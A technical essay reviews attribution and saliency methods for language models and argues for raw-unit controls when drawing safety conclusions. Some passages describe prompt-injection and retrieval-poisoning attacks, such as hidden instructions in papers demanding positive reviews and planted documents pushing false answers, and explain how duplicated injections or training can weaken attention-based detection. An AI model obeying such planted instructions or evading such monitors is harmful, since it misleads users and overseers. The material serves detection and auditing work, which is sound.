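Models can often answer a question about an image without seeing the image, because the wording of the question gives away the answer. A language model may also not need a document in its prompt, because it learned the same fact in training, such as the capital of France. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for documents and adds them to the prompt, but the answer looks the same whether it comes from a document or from the model's weights.

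Knowing where an answer came from matters most when the answer is wrong. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) cites the case of Air Canada, which was liable for its chatbot's false information about bereavement fares. The paper argues that if the airline had known where the chatbot's answer came from, it could have checked it against its official policy.

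### Scoring passages by removing them

Context attribution methods score the sentences or passages in a prompt. One of them, ContextCite, comes from some of the researchers who later developed AT2. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, take a response that the model has already written and measure how probable it remains when parts of the context are missing:

1. They split the context into sources, usually sentences.
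2. They make random versions of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. They run the model on each version and record the log-odds of the original response.
4. They fit a linear formula that predicts these log-odds from the sentences present.

The formula is

ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight wᵢ becomes the sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits the task because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

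If all the sentences are missing, every vᵢ is 0 and the formula gives b. The intercept b therefore estimates the base value, which is the log-odds of the response with no context. The algorithm fits b but returns only the weights.

For example, when asked about an artist who had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, Llama 3 70B named Steven Wilson. The four highest-scoring sentences got 7.96, 5.17, 4.88 and 2.93. Because these scores are raw, a reader can see how large they are. But without the intercept, the reader can't tell how probable the response would have been if the model had received none of the articles.

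Even the intercept would not fully show whether the model could answer from memory, because the log-odds are for the response's exact wording. The response began "According to the text", which a model is unlikely to write without a text, even if it has memorized facts about Wilson's album. A sentence can therefore get a high score even when the model could have produced the fact from memory.

The intercept is also only an extrapolation, because a random version of a 98-sentence context keeps about 49 sentences and almost never removes them all. LASSO adds an error by shrinking the weights. Suppose the log-odds are −3 without a certain sentence and 5 with it, and no other sentence has an effect. The correct weight is then 8 and the intercept −3. If LASSO shrinks the weight to 6, the intercept rises to −2, because the formula still has to match the average output of 1. A single run with no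 context gives the base value directly.

### Where the no-context answer goes

Other context attribution methods treat the no-context answer differently. Leave-one-out scoring never computes it, unless the context has only one passage.

*Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) fits a formula like ContextCite's, with an explicit intercept, and ranks the passages by their weights. The ranking leaves out the intercept, and the paper evaluates the scores only by the quality of the ranking.

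Shapley values include a base value, the output with no documents. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses them to divide the total value of a summary among its source documents. A base value of zero is reasonable here, because without documents there is nothing to summarize. If an analyst also used zero for a question the model can answer without documents, the documents would get credit for information already stored in the model.

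Overlapping documents cause another difficulty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimates Shapley values for retrieved documents with about ten runs per document. It acknowledges that a step in its method assumes independent documents, which is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to repeat each other.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores context tokens by how much they help predict the model's response. TokenSHAP is a different method, which deletes tokens and compares the replies. For each token of the response, TokenShapley looks for places in the context where the preceding text resembles the text before that token. The tokens that follow in those places then vote on what comes next. A set of context tokens has a value of 1 if the vote produces the token that the model wrote, and 0 otherwise.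 A context token gets a high Shapley value if adding it to a set often changes the value from 0 to 1. Because the method doesn't use the model's answer without the context, it can credit "Paris" in a document even if the model would have written "Paris" without the document.

The table also includes two methods that Trinh and colleagues tested alongside ContextCite and TokenShapley. AttriBoT is a fast way to approximate leave-one-out. TracLLM searches long contexts by repeatedly splitting them in half and keeping the highest-scoring parts.

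| Method | What a passage's score measures | Where the no-context answer goes |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Its weight in the fitted formula | Into the intercept, which the algorithm does not return |
| AttriBoT | The fall in the response's log-probability without it | Nowhere |
| Shapley values over documents | Its average effect over all sets of the others | Into the base value |
| TracLLM | The larger of two numbers: twice its leave-one-out effect, or its effect when it is the only passage | Subtracted from the second number |
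| TokenShapley | The votes of its tokens | Nowhere |

A ranked list of passages doesn't show how likely the model was to give the same answer without them. Common tests of attribution methods can miss this too. For example, the linear datamodeling score checks whether attribution scores correctly rank the effects of random deletions. ContextCite scored 0.97 out of 1 on one dataset in tests by Trinh and colleagues. That result doesn't measure the base value, because adding any constant to the predictions would leave it unchanged.

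### Known passages and new passages

In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested what happens to the scores when a model learns the content of some passages. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question came with six passages, three from a collection used to fine-tune the models and three from a collection left out of fine-tuning. GPT-4o helped select relevant passages and joined them into one document, with markers showing where each began.

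The fine-tuning worked. Without any context, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%. The third model was Qwen3-32B.

Trinh and colleagues then compared how each method ranked the six passages before and after fine-tuning. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, is close to 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places:

| Method | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
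|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The agreement is even weaker than it looks, because two random orders of six passages would score about 0.32 on average with the setting used. Some of the rankings therefore had almost nothing in common before and after fine-tuning.

The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also tended to fall after fine-tuning, while those from TokenShapley changed only slightly. This fits how the methods work, since only the first three depend on the probability of the response.

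The second test measured how well the scores separated known passages from new ones. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Trinh and colleagues also varied the threshold for two of the models, and the results stayed near chance.

To get a label from a score, they had to add a rule to each method. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, this was the equal-share rule described earlier, so a passage counted as new if it had at least one sixth of the positive total. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they divided each score by the largest one, giving a value s between 0 and 1. They labelled a passage as new if s was positive and

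s ≥ p(1 − s), or equivalently s ≥ p/(1 + p)

where p measures how well the model recovers the response without context. This rule does include the no-context answer. But the highest-scoring passage always has s = 1, so it always counts as new, even if its raw score was 0.02. The equal-share rule has the same flaw.

The choice of questions makes the task harder still. Trinh and colleagues kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the original model did not. This ensured that the fine-tuned model had learned the answers, but it also meant that it needed none of the six passages, including the new ones. An accurate ablation method could therefore score all six near zero. So a result near chance is good evidence that the scores do not reveal where a passage came from, but weak evidence that they mismeasure the effect of removing it.

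### Ratios with a small denominator

Trinh and colleagues also measured how useful the highest-scoring passages were to the original models, using accuracy instead of the probability of a particular wording. Both of their measures divide by the gain from the full context:

utility = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with no context) / gain

removal impact = (accuracy with the full context − accuracy without the top passages) / gain

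A utility of 1 means that the top passages alone recover the whole gain. On Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages had a utility of 1, but removing them reduced the gain by only 44%, which suggests that the other three passages contained much of the same information.

Both ratios become unstable when the context helps only a little. If the context raises accuracy by 40 percentage points, or about 795 of the 1,987 questions, ten answers that change by chance move either ratio by about 0.01. If it raises accuracy by only 2 points, or about 40 questions, the same ten answers move either ratio by about 0.25.

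The LLaMA3-8B results may have this problem. For ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, all 18 published ratios are multiples of one eighth, to within rounding. A simple explanation would be that the gain in the denominator is only eight units, such as eight questions. Removing TracLLM's top passage had an impact of 0.75, but removing its top two had an impact of only 0.38. The second passage may have misled the model, but such a drop could also occur by chance if the denominator is small.

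*Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) divides by a different quantity, the performance without context:

utility = (performance with context − performance without it) / performance without it

It uses relative gains to capture improvements over poor no-context answers. This ratio is least stable when accuracy without context is close to zero. An increase in accuracy from 0.02 to 0.06 gives a utility of 2, while an increase from 0.60 to 0.90 gives 0.5, although the second gain is more than seven times as large. Publishing the accuracies alongside either ratio would show how large the denominator was.

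### Is a score near zero a mistake?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues intend a passage to score low when the model could have produced its content from memory. They distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support it. If the model would have written "Paris" without the document, the document did not cause the answer, so a score near zero is correct. They acknowledge that users may find this unintuitive.

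Trinh and colleagues argue that such a score misleads people. In their example, a passage correctly states that programmers can use the function df.append() in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. The model may already have this fact in its weights, so the passage gets a low score. Software that discards low-scoring passages would then remove the evidence a user needs to check the answer. They distinguish what a passage's text contributes from what the knowledge in it contributes, and want a method to credit the knowledge even if the model also has it in its weights.

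The two positions are about different questions. Removing the passage shows whether this model needed it for this answer. A person could check whether the passage supports the answer by reading both texts, without running the model. The score is therefore not wrong, but it is misleading when used to decide which evidence to keep.

The stronger part of the objection concerns answers with two sufficient causes. Suppose a researcher has two versions of a model, one that learned a fact and one that did not, and measures the log-odds of the correct answer:

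| | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Fact not in the weights | −3 | 5 |
| Fact in the weights | 5 | 5.5 |

Removing the passage lowers the log-odds by only 0.5 in a model that knows the fact, but adding it raises them by 8 in a model that doesn't. Treating the passage and the memory as two players gives each a Shapley value of 4.25, which reflects that either alone was nearly enough. The 0.5 is the figure needed to decide whether to delete the passage, though the 4.25 might be better for dividing credit. Calculating the 4.25 requires a version of the model without the fact, which is rarely available outside experiments like the one by Trinh and colleagues.

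A low score does not prove that the model answered from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe two other causes: other sentences may contain the same information, or the response may already include it. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the second sentence follows from the first. ContextCite keeps the first sentence in place while it scores the second, so the passage with the birth date may get no credit for the age.

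### Comparing answers across contexts

The simplest way to measure how well the model can answer from memory is a no-input control, which runs the model once more without the input and compares the answer's probability in the two runs. The comparison works best for a short answer, such as a name or a multiple-choice letter, because the probability of a full sentence also depends on its wording.

A single comparison describes one document. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du and colleagues measure how easily contexts in general can change a model's answer to a question. Their susceptibility score is

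χ = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, A is the answer, q is the question and C is a context drawn from a collection. It equals the average persuasion score of those contexts. If half of them make the model certain of one answer and half make it certain of another, the score is 0.69 nats. If the model answers "Paris" with the same probability whatever the context, the score is 0.

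This formula compares each answer with the average answer over the contexts in the collection, not with the answer the model gives without context. If every context changed the answer from "Paris" to "Lyon", the susceptibility would also be 0, because the answer would not depend on which context the model received. A susceptibility score therefore doesn't replace the no-input control.

Du and colleagues tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on 122 topics, such as official languages. For each topic they used 50 real names, 50 invented ones and 600 short contexts. They expected context to influence the models' answers less for real names, which could have appeared in the training data. The 6.9-billion-parameter model clearly showed this difference on 73 of the 122 topics with open questions and on 61 with yes-or-no questions. The smallest model showed no significant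 difference, perhaps because it had learned too few facts.

Familiarity only weakly predicted individual susceptibility scores. The correlation between susceptibility and how often a name and its answer appeared together in the training data was −0.23. Very familiar facts tended to have low scores, but unfamiliar ones could have high or low scores. The experiments used only next-token probabilities, which can't distinguish answers that begin with the same token. The scores also depend on which contexts the researchers chose.

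*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports, using a related measure, that false contexts changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change over time or are in dispute. Surprisingly, the facts that most need updating from a document were therefore harder to update. How often a fact changes predicted this difficulty better than its popularity did.

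Augenstein also warns against relying on artificial tests. Contexts that contradict the model's memory are common in such tests but rare among the documents that real software retrieves. Artificial data exaggerates how often a context pushes the model away from the answer that the context supports. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in a document can show that a model is able to follow the document, but not how often it relies on real documents.

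### Detecting memory inside the model

Brink and colleagues tried to identify the source of an answer from the model's internal vectors. They trained probes, small classifiers that take these vectors as input, on a dataset they call AttriWiki. To build it, they first asked a model about names from Wikipedia articles without showing it the articles. They then removed from the passages any names the model could supply, so that it had to remember them, and left in the names it could not, so that it had to read them. This gave about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

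The main probe, which combines vectors from all the layers at the first token of the answer, reached an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92 on new examples. A more complex probe that used the last token of the name reached up to 0.96. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording helps with the classification but isn't enough to match the probes.

On other datasets, the main probe was also right 92% to nearly 100% of the time on questions that the model could answer only from a passage, and 96% to nearly 100% on questions without a passage. A probe could do well on both just by detecting whether there was a passage. To rule this out, Brink and colleagues paired questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still labelled 92% of the answers as remembered.

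When the correct answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage, the simpler probe's score fell to 0.72 and the more complex probe's fell to 0.54, close to chance. The probes therefore respond partly to the presence of the answer in the prompt, whether or not the passage supports it.

When the model could answer a question from either memory or the context, the probe labelled 87.1% of the answers as read from the context. Brink and colleagues take this to mean that models prefer the context when both sources are available. If so, a model might copy "Paris" from a document even though it would have given the same answer without it. The probe's label would then be correct, and so would a leave-one-out score near zero, because removing the document would barely change the output. But the probe's training data contained no questions that the model could answer from either source, and the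 test with unrelated passages suggests that the probe may instead have been reacting to the presence of the answer in the context.

The probe's two probabilities, for memory and for context, also sum to one, so they cannot show that both sources were sufficient. A high probability for one source also does not show how much the answer would have changed without the passage. Each model needs its own probe, and retraining the model often requires making new data too. The method works less well for answers that do not centre on a particular name.

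The labels still help find errors, because answers that the probe traced to the wrong source were wrong more often. Relying on an irrelevant passage when the answer had to come from memory raised the error rate by up to about 70%, while relying on memory when the answer had to come from the passage raised it by about 30%. Many errors remained even when the model used the right source.

### Averaging over what a token could have been

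In May 2026, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, proposed a score that keeps its raw size. For a prompt token t and a response r, it is

A = log [P(r | whole prompt) / P(r | prompt with t unknown)]

The method treats a token as unknown by replacing it with each token in the vocabulary and averaging the resulting probabilities of the response, giving more weight to replacements that fit the rest of the prompt. A score of 0.69 means the actual token makes the response twice as probable as this average. A negative score means the response would be more probable with some other tokens.

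The researchers tested eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts. Tokens with scores near zero were usually ones the model could guess from the rest of the prompt, except in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Negative scores helped the researchers improve a prompt. Llama 3.2 1B had given a confused answer to a question introduced by the word "Passage", part of which had a negative score. When they changed the word to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent.

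The score has a weakness when the prompt contains a fact that the model already knows. Let B be the probability of the original token given the rest of the prompt. The original token is one of the replacements in the average, so the average is at least B times the probability of the response with the whole prompt. It follows that

A ≤ −log B

Suppose a document contains "The capital of France is Paris", and the model would guess "Paris" with a probability of 0.95 from the other words alone. The score of "Paris" can then be at most 0.05, even if the model copied its answer from the document and would have answered "Lyon" if the document had said "Lyon". A token can therefore score near zero even when the model used it.

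The calculation also takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, scoring each token requires 100,000 altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most probable replacements, which would make it faster.

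## Which safety conclusions saliency can support

Most safety conclusions about language models depend on the size of an effect, which a normalized share leaves out. Suppose a safety rule in the prompt gets 60% of the attribution for a refusal, but the whole prompt raised the log-odds of refusing by only 0.02. The rule contributed just 0.012. In another model, the rule gets 10% of a total increase of 8, so it contributed 0.8, or 67 times as much. The first model barely relied on the rule and the second relied on it far more, even though the rule's share was six times larger in the first.

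People often draw four conclusions from saliency maps of language models:

| Conclusion | What a normalized share can hide | Raw quantity that would support the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model relied on the evidence or rule in its prompt | The output would have been the same without it | Change in log-odds after removing or reversing the evidence or rule |
| The model did not rely on a forbidden cue | A small share of a large total can change the decision | Change in the output when only the cue changes |
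| This passage caused the output | Some passage always ranks first, and duplicates divide the credit | How often the output recurs without the passage and its duplicates |
| The model used its own written reasoning | The answer may have been settled before the reasoning began | Change in log-odds after removing or altering the reasoning |

### Evidence and rules in the prompt

When a document is dark on the saliency map, readers tend to conclude that the answer came from it. That conclusion can be badly wrong if the model could have answered without the document. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, on questions the model could answer without any of the passages, attribution scores separated known passages from new ones hardly better than chance.

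Attribution works much better when the model could not have known the answer. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) tested this with planted documents. For each of 100 questions per dataset, an attack generated five documents supporting a false answer, and a search engine retrieved 50 passages for the prompt. Its method, which scores passages by attention weights, selected the five most influential. On the HotpotQA dataset, 95% of the passages it selected were malicious, compared with 80% for TracLLM.

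A model is unlikely to produce an attacker's false answer from memory, so when it gives that answer, the planted documents probably had a large effect. A method's high score for tracing those documents is therefore weak evidence that it can show whether a model relied on a true document. Running the model without the true document tests this reliance directly.

Removing a rule can show that a model reacts to it, but a model can react strongly to a rule without following it. For example, a rule against mentioning a competitor might make the competitor's name more likely. Reversing the rule helps to show whether the model follows it. If the log-odds of refusing a medical question are −1 with no rule, 4 with a rule to refuse and −3 with a rule to answer, the model is following the rule, at least for this question. If the log-odds are 4 in all three cases, the refusal comes from training, even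 if the rule receives a large share of the attribution.

### Forbidden cues

An auditor can't conclude that a model ignored an applicant's gender just because gender gets 2% of the attribution, since many words share the total in a long application. If the absolute scores sum to 40 in log-odds, 2% is 0.8, enough to raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.69.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether attribution can reveal such cues in hate speech detection. They used online comments that mention race, gender or religion, and swapped the words for one group with those for another. Their measure of unfairness for a comment x is

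U(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′)|

where f is the probability of the label that the model gave the original comment, and the average runs over the versions x′ that name other groups. They then computed 16 variants of attribution scores, took the largest absolute score among the group words, and checked whether it correlated with U.

Several variants worked well. Deleting words worked best for BERT models, and the length of the gradient vector was among the best measures for Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Raw scores gave better results than normalized ones. The researchers flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions with the highest raw scores for race. Swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest. Asking Qwen3-4B which predictions were biased worked far worse. The model flagged only 86, and these were less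 sensitive to the swap than the others.

Raw scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues ranked models by their average score for group words and compared this with measuring U directly on 200 to 500 validation comments. None of the attribution methods consistently matched the direct measurement, and many took more computation. They suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how the attributions behave. An auditor who wants to certify that a model does not use gender should therefore test it by swapping the gender in its inputs, and use attribution only to find suspicious predictions.

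The swap test has gaps too. U averages over the other groups before taking the absolute value, so if swapping in one religion raises the probability by 10 points and swapping in another lowers it by 10, U is zero. Listing each change separately would avoid this. A model can also infer a person's group from a name or dialect that is not on the list of words to swap.

Developers can train a model so that sensitive words get low attribution scores. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues used such training to reduce bias, then repeated their test for detecting it. Attention scores became much less useful, especially if the training had targeted attention, but deleting words still revealed biased predictions. Low attention scores are therefore poor evidence that a model is fair if its training rewarded them.

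### Passages that cause an output

Tracing a prompt injection means finding the planted text that produced an unwanted output. Wang, Geng and colleagues describe a Nikkei investigation, which reported that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers, such as a demand for only positive reviews. If a language model praises one of these papers and the hidden instruction has the highest attribution score, the instruction still may not have caused the praise, because the paper might be good. An analyst can test this by generating reviews with and without the instruction and comparing how often they are positive.

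A ranking cannot show that the prompt contained no attack. *TracLLM* (2025) defines the task as finding the K texts that contribute most, where the user sets K in advance. AttnTrace returned five texts by default in the tests. Either method would therefore flag texts in a harmless prompt too. This matters less when the methods are used as intended, after someone has identified a malicious output.

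Duplicates cause the opposite error, because they can make each copy's share small. Suppose an attacker plants m instructions that each suffice to produce the output. Wang, Geng and colleagues prove a limit on the attention that any one of the important tokens can receive:

α_max ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) × exp(−‖q‖ √(2mλ/d)))

q is the query vector, d is its number of coordinates, and λ measures how much the important tokens' key vectors vary. If the keys are identical, λ is zero and the limit is 1/m. With ten identical instructions, none can get more than 10% of a head's attention, even if together they determine the output. In a HotpotQA experiment that planted more documents while keeping the context length fixed, the largest attention weight fell, which is consistent with the theorem.

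AttnTrace reduces this problem by scoring many random subsets of the texts, which are less likely to contain several copies of the attack. It also averages only the highest attention weights within each text. AttnTrace reports that these weights tended to fall on a few tokens, such as full stops.

To confirm the result, Wang, Geng and colleagues define an attack success rate before and after removing the selected texts. Their prompt injection tests placed the same malicious instruction at five random points in contexts averaging more than 10,000 words, so the removal has to include every copy. Deleting only one could easily leave the output unchanged.

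Attention-based tracing is also difficult to apply to commercial models, because their weights are usually secret. The researchers propose using an open model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, to trace an output from GPT-5. The attention scores describe how Llama processes the text, but GPT-5 may have processed it differently. Anyone with access to GPT-5 can test the suspected text directly by removing it and running GPT-5 again.

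### The model's own reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, a saliency map can give that reasoning most of the attribution even if it barely affected the answer. Readers may then wrongly conclude that the model relied on the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", and the log-odds of "B" are 4.3 with the reasoning and 4.0 without it. The map could give that last sentence 95% of the attribution even though the reasoning added only 0.3. The map could look the same if the log-odds without the reasoning were −1, in which case the model would have needed the reasoning to favor "B".

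As a further check, an analyst can change a number in an intermediate step of the reasoning, keep the question fixed, and see whether the answer changes to match. Deleting the reasoning may only show that the model answers badly in an unfamiliar format.

Published evidence on this conclusion is thinner than on the others. AT2's success with a reasoning model suggests that attention can help show which steps matter. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues found that reasoning models' predictions were attributed mainly to the intermediate steps rather than the input text, which complicated the analysis, so they left these models out of their study.

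A saliency map of the final answer can miss a forbidden cue that affects the answer through the model's written reasoning. Suppose changing an applicant's gender shifts the log-odds of rejection by 0.1 when the reasoning is held fixed, but by 3 when the model writes new reasoning for the changed application. Almost all of the effect then passes through the reasoning, so the map would give gender a tiny score even though the decision depended on it. A test that swaps the applicant's gender therefore has to let the model write new reasoning.

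*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier to look for mistakes in a model's written reasoning. The classifier uses statistics from attribution graphs of the model's internal computation, such as the number of active features. It tests whether a step is correct, but a step may be correct even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer.

### Attribution graphs

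An attribution graph shows how information passes through a model's internal parts to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the current version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each layer of the model has an MLP, which processes every token's vector separately. They replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates them using features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features match a recognizable concept, such as the word "digital".

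The imitation is imperfect. In an 18-layer test model, even the largest transcoder matched the original's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore add back what the transcoder got wrong on each prompt they study and hold the attention weights at their original values. The result matches the original model exactly, but only on that prompt, because the corrections are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

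In the graph, these corrections are error nodes. The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely output tokens. An error node sends influence to later nodes but receives none, so an analyst cannot trace it back to the prompt. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and the researchers could not determine what triggered the refusal.

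Each edge has a raw weight a_ts, which is how much node s adds to the input of node t. The raw weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, so they keep both size and sign. To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values (or set negative weights to zero) and divide by the sum:

A_ts = |a_ts| / Σ_k |a_tk|

Normalization scales the absolute weights of each node's incoming edges so that they sum to one. Raw weights of 3.0 and −2.9 become 51% and 49%, although they nearly cancel and the negative one opposes the output. Raw weights of 0.030 and 0.029 give the same percentages, although they are a hundred times smaller.

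The influence of one node on another is the total strength of all the paths between them, where the strength of a path is the product of its normalized edges:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

A path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. The pruning step ranks nodes by their influence on the output tokens, keeps those that account for about 80% of the total, and then keeps the edges that account for 98% of what remains. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* uses the same thresholds by default. Because these thresholds are relative, even a prompt with almost no effect on the output produces a graph of apparently important nodes.

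Pruning makes the graph readable but removes some of the explanation. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the default threshold kept 55 nodes and gave a graph completeness score of 0.70, while a threshold of 95% kept 236 nodes and gave a score of 0.87.

### What the graph scores report

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores that measure how much of a graph avoids error nodes. The graph completeness score is the fraction of nodes' incoming edges that come from features or tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Despite its name, it does not test whether attribution scores add up to the total effect. The replacement score is the fraction of paths from the prompt to the output that run entirely through features.

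Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 70% of its input from the prompt and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The graph completeness score, counted over the two nodes that receive input, is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.76

The graph completeness score is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit for a path that an error node interrupts further back. On one prompt from a patent text, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reaches about 0.95 and 0.8 on two small open models.

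Neither score measures how much the prompt changed the output. Multiplying all the raw weights into an output by 250 would leave both scores the same, because normalization cancels the factor. A replacement score of 0.61 therefore does not mean the graph explains 61% of the output's log-odds. An analyst could recover some of this information by printing the raw weights into the output node, but comparing the output with what the model produces without the input requires another run.

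The scores also vary for reasons that are hard to interpret. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* found that both scores rose with conversation length in 300 test conversations. This may be because the tokens' own embeddings have a smaller share of the influence in longer contexts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that the website Neuronpedia uses the same two names for scores that count only the features the user has grouped into a simplified graph, so its scores are not directly comparable with the originals.

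An attribution graph can also score highly while omitting the most interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The choice depended on attention patterns, which the method holds fixed and does not explain. A graph like this cannot show whether a model relied on a document or rule.

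### Testing a graph by intervention

Because the graph describes an imitation of the model, Ameisen and colleagues test the graph's predictions on the original model. They change the activation of selected features, run the rest of the model, and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku normally answers 95. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98. The last digit changed, but the part of the calculation that estimates the size of the sum still worked.

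Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention fixed, a direct connection in the graph is almost certain to appear in the experiment, so the effects further along the path are the informative ones. The researchers also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to make features negative because setting them to zero changed too little.

A broader test on 20 prompts removed each feature in turn. The graph's influence values and the measured effects on other features had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, which supports the ranking but not the sizes. Another test compared how disturbances spread through the imitation and through the original. One layer later, the directions of the changes were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the errors grew over further layers and were much worse for size than for direction. The graphs are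 therefore better evidence about which features matter than about how much they matter.

Interventions need their own controls, because changing many features at once might disrupt a model whatever the features represent. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares each intervention with one on the same number of random features from the same layers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* lists six ways in which ablation experiments often differ, and finds that tests of whether a circuit explains a behaviour are highly sensitive to these differences.

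In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that methods based on activations, including transcoders, do not yet represent the model's mechanisms faithfully enough. They instead split the model's own weights into simple components. During training, they remove supposedly unnecessary components in the combinations most likely to damage the output, and require the output to stay intact. This is a harder test than removing a few chosen features, but so far they have applied it to a language model with only 67 million parameters.

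### What readers infer from coloured text

A misleading display can cause readers to misinterpret even accurate scores. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), showed 50 people 150 short reviews with randomly coloured words. The participants believed the colours came from a model that judges whether reviews are positive. They rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

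The colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, but irrelevant properties also affected them. People gave higher ratings to words in shorter sentences and to words with strong positive or negative meanings. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, and they also rose as people saw more examples. A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and practice.

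A word of a given colour also got a lower rating when more of the other words were darker. One participant said they rated a word 3 because it had the third-darkest of four shades. Schuff and colleagues conclude that people judge colours relative to each other, without a fixed point of reference. The German study did not confirm this effect of rank, but a third study with real Integrated Gradients scores did. If readers judge this way, they may not be able to tell from a pale map on a common scale that nothing mattered much.

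Bar charts removed the effect of word length in the third study. Adding a numbered log-odds axis would also give readers the missing point of reference. However, participants in these experiments answered questions about single words, not about whether the model had depended on the sentence at all. In a later user study, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues found that attribution signals can help people audit a model for fairness.

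### Has saliency taught us anything new?

Some researchers doubt that saliency is worth repairing. They argue that it has rarely revealed anything new about a model, because it only describes inputs the analyst already has. In their view, the analyst could learn as much by running the model on varied test cases and looking for patterns, and saliency gives little help in predicting behaviour on very different inputs. They grant one exception, in which people used a text classifier's token scores to find small rewrites that would fool it, but this took a lot of human effort and found only rewrites close to existing examples.

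The fairness experiment partly supports them, since swapping group words took fewer resources and was more reliable than attribution for choosing a model. But the analyst has to know which words to swap, and a long prompt with an unknown attack may have thousands of possible deletions. AttnTrace suggests five texts in about 10 seconds, while TracLLM takes more than 100, and an analyst can then test the suggestions by removing them. Saliency is most useful for this kind of search, but removing the texts gives better evidence for the safety conclusion itself.

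### A procedure

A report that uses saliency to support a safety conclusion should include five steps:

1. **Run the no-input control.** Remove the document, rule, cue or reasoning in question and record the output. Keep the rest of the prompt the same.
2. **Report three numbers in raw units.** These are the base value, the total effect and the sum of the absolute scores, preferably in log-odds.
3. **Estimate a noise floor.** Score meaningless or shuffled inputs of the same length, and record their total effects and highest scores.
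4. **Use a common scale.** Colour all the maps in a comparison against the same maximum, and print the raw scores.
5. **Confirm by ablation.** Remove the highest-scoring parts, separately and together, and measure the change in the output.

If an analyst sets the noise floor at the highest score among 19 meaningless inputs, a twentieth from the same source has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. Random words may be too strange to be a fair comparison, and shuffled text may keep the one word that matters. Using both as meaningless inputs helps reveal these problems.

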